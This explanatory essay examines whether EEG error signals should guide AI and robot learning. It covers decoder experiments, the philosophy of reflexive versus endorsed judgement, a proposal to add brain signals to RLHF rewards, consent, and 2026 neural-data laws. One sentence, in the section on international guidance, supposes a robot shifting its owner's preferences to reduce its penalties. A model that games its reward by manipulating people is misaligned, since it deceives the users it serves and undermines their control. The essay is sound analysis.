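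Each participant completed 140 trials and rated each one by moving a slider. The researchers split each person's ratings at the median and trained a decoder to tell the upper half from the lower half, using about half a second of EEG after each grasp. The decoder was right 70% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of high ratings it found with the share of its "high" answers that were correct, was 0.8. That is only 0.13 above what a decoder would score by always answering "high", given equal numbers of high and low ratings.

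The learning program then chose the feedback for each new trial. Its reward was the person's ratings in one block and the decoder's output in the other. The program stopped when it had chosen the same feedback five times in a row. The researchers counted the result as correct if that feedback had the highest average rating in the first 140 trials.

| Source of the reward | People for whom the program found the top-rated feedback |
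|---|---|
| Ratings | 3 of 8 |
| EEG | 2 of 8 |

The program failed with both sources for four of the eight people. A program that settled on one of the four kinds of feedback at random would be correct for two people in eight on average, and for three or more about a third of the time. These results therefore give no good evidence that either version learned what people preferred, and certainly none that one was better than the other.

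The average number of trials before the program stopped was the same for both sources, but the number varied too much for the researchers to show that the two were equivalent. In an earlier version of the paper, Gehrke and colleagues called the program's performance "comparable" and concluded that neural feedback could effectively guide personalisation. In the published version, they describe it as poor. Both descriptions are accurate, since the program performed about equally badly with both sources.

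The ratings were a weak basis for training the decoder because they were closer to measuring expectations than preferences. Participants rated how far they agreed that the virtual experience seemed consistent with their experiences in the real world. Someone might enjoy hearing a "plop" when she picks up a block but still give it a low rating because real blocks don't make that noise. The decoder would then learn to treat her brain response to a sound she likes as a low reward.

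The ratings also rose with repetition when the object only changed colour and when the glove vibrated. Because high ratings were more common later in those conditions, a decoder could have learned partly to distinguish late trials from early ones, perhaps from signs of tiredness in the EEG. Gehrke and colleagues add that using the slider required a large arm movement, so fatigue may have affected the ratings as well.

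A decoder trained on ratings inherits their errors. Suppose a person's quick ratings agree with her endorsed evaluations 80% of the time, and the decoder agrees with her ratings 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the decoder agrees with her endorsed evaluations in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. The second term covers cases in which the decoder misreads a wrong rating and so matches her endorsed evaluation by chance.

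Training a decoder on enough trials can remove some of the faults in the ratings. If a participant occasionally lets go of the slider too soon, those slips will be scattered across all kinds of trial, so the decoder can average them out and could become more accurate than a single rating. But an experiment that uses the ratings as the correct answers would not reveal this improvement, because every disagreement with them would count as the decoder's mistake. The image-satisfaction study by Zhang and colleagues has this limitation.

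Averaging does not help when the ratings consistently leave something out. If a vibration feels realistic but makes the wrist sore the next day, every rating from the session will be too high. The decoder will learn to associate the brain response to that vibration with a good experience, and more trials will strengthen that association.

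## Whether a reflexive signal should ever outrank an endorsed evaluation

Even if a decoder read the brain response of the kitchen robot's owner perfectly, that response could conflict with her considered judgement, and the engineer would still have to decide which one the robot should follow.

A person's answer is not always an endorsed evaluation, because people sometimes answer out of tiredness, politeness or fear. A brain response that contradicts such an answer may not contradict anything the person would stand by.

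### Why endorsement has authority

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to control what he does. He has both desires but identifies only with the second. If he acts on the craving, he can reasonably feel that a force other than his own has moved him. A scanner might show that the craving is the stronger desire, but for Frankfurt that would not make it the desire that represents the addict.

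Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so adding it to a conflict between desires doesn't settle the conflict. He looked instead to what a person judges worth pursuing. The disagreement matters for theories of free will, but an unexamined reflex is not decisive on either view.

Ideal-advisor accounts give less weight to what people endorse. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything relevant about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and Railton identifies Lonnie's good with what this better-informed self would want for him. Lonnie's craving and his sincere request for milk are both poor guides to his good. But telling him about his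 dehydration could change his request within seconds, while the craving might persist. Nobody can consult a fully informed self, so a judgement made with good information and time to think is usually the best available substitute.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposes a test for which moral judgements to trust. He sets aside those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, and calls the rest considered judgements. People then adjust their principles to fit these judgements, and sometimes the judgements to fit the principles, until the two agree. A response half a second after a robot swerves towards someone's head would fail Rawls's test. However, Rawls doesn't require people to derive each judgement from a principle. In an earlier paper he excluded judgements reached that way because he wanted to test principles against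 judgements. A quick judgement could therefore count if the person was calm, informed and confident.

### When feelings are better than principles

Railton later defended quick feelings in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), arguing that emotional responses come from a learning system that experience can tune to what is valuable or risky. People may therefore be right to feel that something is wrong before they can explain why. In one of his examples, siblings play Russian roulette and come away unharmed. Someone who can't point to any harm but still thinks the siblings acted badly is not being irrational, because the game was dangerous however it ended.

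Nomy Arpaly argues in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) that people sometimes act more rationally when they act against their best judgement. She describes Emily, who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and sad. Emily's feelings respond to real reasons why the programme doesn't suit her, although she hasn't recognised them as reasons. When she leaves on an impulse, she acts sensibly, even though she thinks she is being foolish.

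Arpaly's best-known case is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft and sets out to turn him in. When two armed men ask about his companion, Huck finds he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because his reluctance is a response to Jim's personhood rather than mere squeamishness. He has come to see Jim as a person during their time together, even though his principles deny that this matters.

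Huck's case is a counterexample to the rule that considered principles should always take priority, but it doesn't support the opposite rule. Consider a man who sincerely rejects racism but feels uneasy when a black neighbour comes to the door. His feelings and principles also conflict, but his principles are better. A recording of his unease would not show whether he resembled Huck, because that depends on what the feeling responds to and whether that is a good reason for it.

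In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Joshua Greene compares automatic emotional responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the conditions they were designed for. Evolution, culture and personal experience have shaped our automatic responses. Greene says that when none of these has prepared us for a problem, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our reflexes to handle it well, so we should rely more on deliberate reasoning.

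Household robots are too new for evolution or most cultures to have tuned people's responses to them, so only personal experience could have done so. If error-related potentials behave like prediction errors, they will be strongest when a robot's behaviour is new to its owner, which is when Greene would trust them least. In that case, the response to the robot's usual behaviour will have faded by the time the owner has enough experience to have well-tuned reactions.

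### Whether these arguments survive if the signal is mostly surprise

In the one-step formula, signal = r − V, V is the value a person has learned to expect, and the signal only corrects it. Railton gives good reasons to trust a well-trained V, but they don't carry over to a decoder that detects only the signal, because it doesn't measure V. When someone correctly expects a bad outcome, for example, her signal is zero even though she has learned that the outcome is bad.

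Surprise can still be useful when expectations are good. Gary Klein, in *Sources of Power* (1998), describes a fire commander whose crew was fighting what looked like a small kitchen fire. The living room was hotter and quieter than such a fire could explain. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards because the main fire was in the basement. His unease came from a violated expectation, and a novice who didn't know how a kitchen fire should sound might have felt nothing. The unease was a reason to stop and look again because it showed that he had misunderstood the situation, but it did not show which of two outcomes he preferred.

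Arpaly's argument transfers less well to reflexive signals. Huck grew up among people who returned runaways, so letting Jim go was unusual. A response to violated expectations would probably have been larger when he protected Jim than when he set out to betray him. A surprise decoder's output would have matched the customs he had learned rather than the sympathy that Arpaly admires. Emily's case has a similar problem. Her unhappiness in the laboratory lasted for months, but a surprise response would have faded as the dull days became familiar.

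The case for reflexes is therefore strongest for feelings that persist and respond to good reasons, and the ErrP does not reliably do either. Some other brain signals may meet these conditions better. In their food experiment, Litt and colleagues found regions whose activity followed value and not salience, and Railton's argument would apply more directly to a signal from those regions.

### The case for training AI on brain data

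*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes the most optimistic case for using such signals. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. The paper is theoretical and presents no experiment.

He begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI models in which people rate a model's outputs and a program learns to predict the ratings. He argues that ratings "only capture partial valuation processes". Everything people write, say or click originates in brain activity, so brain activity contains more information than their observable actions do. Even an imperfect recording might therefore capture something useful that the ratings miss, such as hesitation, effort or the value of an option the person nearly chose. Some valuation processes are automatic, which he thinks gives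 the data "a degree of objectivity and immediacy".

In the training method he proposes, each output would earn:

**total reward = predicted rating + α × valuation signal**

A further term, which standard training also uses, discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The valuation signal would come from areas such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people judge what things are worth. A second program would learn to predict the signal for outputs that nobody had viewed in a scanner. Donoso expects adding EEG to existing rating sessions would cost little, while fMRI would be more expensive but more informative.

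It's hard to dispute that ratings are incomplete, but extra information about a person isn't necessarily information about what she values on reflection. Brain recordings from Frankfurt's addict would contain a great deal of information about his craving, and a model trained on them would learn to supply the drug. A recording also can't contain thinking that hasn't happened yet, like that of the student who took a week to reconsider her exam result. Automatic responses are objective only in the sense that people can't easily fake them, which is also true of Lonnie's craving for milk.

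Donoso describes brain data as a complement to ratings, not a replacement, but whether that holds depends on α, the weight given to the signal. Suppose a person rates two answers 1 and 0.6, but the signal is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The first answer scores 1 + 0.2α and the second 0.6 + 0.8α, so the second wins whenever α is above about 0.67. The signal would then outrank her judgement without anyone having decided that it should, and she wouldn't see it happen. This could be an improvement if her rating was careless, but if it was considered, the model has learned to give her the answer she judged worse.

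Some of Donoso's other suggestions avoid this problem. He proposes using signs of confidence to decide how much weight to give each rating, and signs of novelty or salience to choose which outputs people evaluate. Neither use reverses anyone's rating, and the second would work even if the signal reflected only surprise.

Donoso cites the image-generation study by Zhang and colleagues as possible early evidence for the approach. However, they treated people's ratings as the correct answers, so the study can't show that EEG contains something valuable that ratings miss, and Donoso's argument depends on that. A better test would be to ask people to reconsider their ratings a week later, with more information, and check whether the brain data from the first session helped to predict which ratings they would change.

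### Pain and the patient's own report

Doctors, insurers and courts have faced a similar choice when a patient says her back hurts, a scan shows nothing unusual, and money depends on whether they believe her. In 2017, a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain examined whether brain imaging could decide such cases. Its consensus statement, *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain* by Davis and colleagues, concluded that it was not warranted to use imaging to support or dispute a claim of chronic pain, effectively as a lie detector.

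One reason is that pain is subjective, so researchers must rely on people's reports to learn which brain patterns accompany it. Another is that a pattern that separates groups of people on average may be wrong about the individual in court. The activity is also less specific to pain than it first appeared. In *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, Salomons and colleagues (2016) scanned two people born unable to feel pain. Pressing a normally painful stimulus against their skin activated the same network of regions as in people who could feel pain.

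*Determinants of laser-evoked EEG responses* (Iannetti et al., 2008) describes an even closer parallel to the problem with ErrPs. Participants received three identical painful laser pulses, one second apart. The second and third pulses evoked a much smaller EEG response than the first but hurt no less. Anyone who trusted the EEG over the participants' reports would have concluded that the pain was fading. The response depended heavily on how much each pulse stood out, and a robot's tenth misplaced cup no longer stands out.

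Better technology might weaken some of these objections. Wager and colleagues (2013) found an fMRI pattern that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94% sensitivity and specificity in healthy volunteers. If such a test worked for chronic pain in individuals, it might justify doubting someone's report of their pain.

A report of pain describes an experience and can be false, but an endorsed evaluation is more than a description of a feeling. When the kitchen robot's owner decides that it must not open her lodger's letters, a scan showing that she enjoys reading them would not prove her wrong, because she may know about the enjoyment and have decided against it. An accurate scan could undermine her claim to feel no temptation, but it would not determine what she should decide.

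Two notes to the association's 2020 definition of pain say that others should respect a person's report of pain, and that being unable to communicate doesn't rule pain out. So doctors can respect reports of pain without ignoring people who can't give them.

### Four roles for the signal

A signal can influence a machine without overriding the person's own judgement. It could prompt the machine to ask a question or pause, or it could break a tie when the person rates two options equally.

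Suppose the kitchen robot performs 200 actions a day and its owner would object to 10 of them. Its decoder detects 80% of the actions she objects to and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. That gives 8 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 30% of the alarms are correct.

| Role | What the robot does with 27 alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask | Asks 27 questions and learns of 8 objections | Interruptions |
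| Temporary stop | Pauses 27 times until the owner decides | Delay, and danger if stopping is unsafe |
| Tie-breaker | Ignores the alarm unless her judgement leaves the options level | A bias towards whatever she expects |
| Final word | Cancels all 27 actions | 19 of them were actions she accepted |

In every role, the decoder misses two objections, so the robot shouldn't treat silence as approval.

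Using the signal only as a tie-breaker looks better statistically. If the owner is as likely to object to an action as to accept it, the same alarm is right about 89% of the time (0.40 / 0.45), because objections are more common to begin with. But this figure holds only if the decoder detects objections. If it mostly detects surprise, it will break ties in favour of the familiar option. That does little harm when she is truly indifferent, but more when the options seem equal only because she hasn't thought about them yet.

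Asking a user to confirm her answer interrupts her and can also influence what she says. A robot that asks "Are you sure?" only when her answer conflicts with the decoder's output could wear her down, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can invent reasons for a preference when pressed. The robot should ask a neutral question and treat her answer as final, even if the decoder's output still conflicts with it.

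The table gives a judgement about each role in four difficult cases.

| Case | Prompt to ask | Temporary stop | Tie-breaker | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person cannot speak or move | Yes, through any channel she can control | Yes, if stopping is safe | Sometimes, alongside her known wishes | No |
| Split-second danger | Too slow | Yes | No time to identify a tie | No, control returns to her afterwards |
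| Suspected self-deception | Yes | Before irreversible steps | Weak grounds | No |
| Suspected coercion | Only in private | Only if it doesn't expose her | No | No |

#### People who cannot report

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and in its late stages it can leave people with no reliable way to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues built their image interface with such users in mind, but their participants were healthy, with a mean age of 21.5, and supplied the training ratings by pressing buttons. People who can't press a button would be unable to provide ratings this way, and a decoder trained on healthy young adults may not work for them.

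Their program also lets the signal determine the final choice. It accepts an image and stops as soon as the decoder estimates at least a 50% probability of satisfaction. A wrong picture matters little, but the same rule would be alarming if the program were deciding whether to continue someone's breathing support.

Many people who appear unable to answer can respond deliberately through their brain activity, which is a better option than relying on a reflex. Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, asked patients in a scanner to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, which activate different brain areas. Five of 54 patients could do this. One then used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life, and the researchers could check his answers. Bodien and colleagues (2024) found that 60 of 241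 people who showed no visible response to commands followed them in their brain activity. Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) reported that a man with advanced ALS, who could no longer move even his eyes reliably, learned to spell sentences by raising and lowering the brain activity recorded by implanted electrodes.

These people produced their signals on purpose, so the recordings restored their ability to report. An involuntary response can help show that someone is aware or that a question is worth asking. If the person can then answer deliberately, that answer should count for more than the involuntary response.

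Some people will have no way to express an endorsed evaluation. Their carers usually rely on their earlier instructions, on what people who know them think they would choose, and on their present comfort. When this evidence is evenly balanced, a brain response could help carers choose between two kinds of music or two positions in bed. It should count for less in a decision about treatment, because surprise at a new procedure could look like refusal. Brain injury can also weaken or abolish the response, so its absence would not show consent.

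Someone diagnosed early could rate examples to calibrate a decoder while she can still speak, and say how she wants others to use it later. Her carers could then use the signal in a way she had endorsed, although they would need to check whether the decoder still worked as her illness progressed.

#### Split-second danger

The case for acting on a reflex is strongest when there is no time to reflect. A stop is worthwhile if:

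**p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop**

Here p is the probability that an alarm is correct. Suppose one robot movement in 1,000 is dangerous and the decoder has the same error rates as before. Then p is only about 0.8%, but stopping still makes sense if the harm is more than 125 times as bad as a needless pause. A possible blow to the head from a robot arm easily meets that condition. The signal also doesn't need to reveal what the person prefers, because almost anything unexpected near a heavy machine is a reason to stop.

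Stopping can itself cause injury, for example if a robot freezes while lifting a patient, or a car brakes on a motorway because a billboard startled the passenger. Such a machine would have to move to a safe position before stopping.

The signal's delay also limits the benefit. By the time a typical ErrP reaches its largest peak, an arm moving at one metre per second has travelled about 32 centimetres, and decoding the signal takes further time. A proximity sensor could react sooner. In a simulated-driving study, Haufe and colleagues (2011) used brain and muscle signals to detect emergency braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than they could from pedal movements. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 3.6 metres in that time. That is a real gain, but the drivers were about to brake anyway, so the signals didn't overrule them.

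#### Self-deception and coercion

Emily might tell a career-planning program that she loves chemistry while her brain responses suggest otherwise. Arpaly's argument gives the program a reason to raise the subject, but not to withdraw her from the course, since a bad week, an unkind supervisor or surprise could produce the same recording. If Emily reconsiders after hearing about the pattern, she may come to endorse what her feelings had suggested. If she reflects and still wants to stay, the decision is hers, even though she may be wrong. A temporary pause makes sense before a step she can't reverse, such as signing away her savings, as long as she can end the pause.

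Coercion is different because the person may already know what she wants. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner tells it to report her movements to her partner, and he is standing beside her. If she gave the instruction out of fear, it is not an endorsed evaluation, and her real judgement may agree with the brain response. But a robot that hesitates and asks whether she means it could put her in danger. It should wait until she is alone to ask, or put her in touch with a person who can help.

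The partner could use the same headset recording to check whether she objected to his demands, and punish objections she had managed to hide. A signal that can protect someone from coercion also removes one of her defences against it, the ability to hide her reaction.

### Consent to a response that nobody can withhold

People can't withhold an error-related potential (ErrP) the way they can refuse to answer a question. The DFG final report on implicit control makes the same point about emotional states, which people "cannot prevent a computer from detecting and using". People therefore have to consent before the recording starts, and they need a way to end it.

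Agreeing to wear a headset doesn't mean agreeing to every use of its signals. A person might allow a robot to detect danger but not to learn her tastes, or to learn her tastes but not to share them. The DFG project also identified "cognitive probing", in which a computer does something to see how the brain responds. A robot that occasionally tries another shelf to learn its owner's preferences is doing this. The same technique could test her reactions to political slogans or photographs of her colleagues without her answering any questions or even noticing the test.

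*Salience versus valence in implicit cursor control* suggests that the ethical stakes depend on whether the cursor had access to people's subjective preferences. That is partly right, but responses to surprise can also reveal private information. Martinovic and colleagues (2012) flashed images such as bank logos and numbers at people wearing a consumer EEG headset. The P300 responses showed what people recognised, regardless of whether they liked it, and helped to narrow down which bank they used and the first digit of their PIN.

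Consent also limits how high the signal can rank. When the owner switches the decoder off, she is making a judgement about how she wants the robot to treat her. If the signal outranked all such judgements, it would outrank that one too, and she could no longer withdraw her consent.

A user can still give the signal temporary priority. She might set her wheelchair to brake when it detects alarm, even while she is pushing the joystick forward. The reflex would then outrank her instruction because she had chosen this arrangement earlier, after thinking it over, much as Ulysses ordered his crew to ignore him when he heard the Sirens. She should be able to cancel the arrangement when she is calm.

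#### International guidance

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, reflects several of these concerns. It prohibits open and implicit pressure to use neurotechnology. It asks governments to require an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects neural data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. Use at work must be strictly voluntary, and employees must be able to opt out at any time. The guidance also covers data such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when someone uses them to infer mental states, so it would still apply to a company that replaced EEG with a camera for that purpose.

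The Recommendation is not legally binding. It also advises governments to restrict the use of neural data for nudging and to ban its manipulative use in recommender systems, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. This advice is relevant to a robot that changes its owner's expectations or preferences to reduce its penalties. In September 2026, the European Group on Ethics raised a similar concern in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. It warned that neuro-AI systems could shape people's thinking through continuous feedback, and argued that rules about data alone would not be enough.

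#### Neural-data laws in 2026

In the United States, most of the new law comes from the states. Pluribus News counted five state laws by mid-2026, in Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. There is no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case.

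The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the governor signed in May, comes closest to addressing whether a reflexive signal should outrank an endorsed evaluation. It recognises rights to neural privacy, to freedom of thought, to change one's decision about neurotechnology, and to protection from unauthorised access to or manipulation of brain activity. The version the House passed had a stronger aim, to stop devices from "bypassing the conscious decision making" of people who had not consented, but the final act omits that express ban. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) had listed the original bill among those that would let individuals sue, but the enacted text contains no such provision and no penalty. An advisory council must propose definitions of the key terms by January 2027.

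The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026), approved in September, bars employers, with some exceptions, from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or recognise an individual's emotions. HR Dive reported before the signing that the bill defined neural data as measurements of nervous-system activity, excluding anything inferred from non-neural information, and would still permit surveillance tools that ensure safety. A factory that trained its robots on workers' ErrPs would probably need to qualify for an exception. An emergency stop is more likely to qualify than a system that learns which workers dislike which tasks.

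Delaware followed the more common approach and added neural data to an existing list of sensitive information. The governor signed two privacy bills in September (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses*, 2026). The changes take effect on 1 January 2027 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law*, 2026).

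Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data in this way is insufficient. A privacy law can require the kitchen robot's maker to ask before recording its owner's brain and to keep the recordings secure. The maker could comply fully and still sell a robot that follows her reflexes instead of her instructions.
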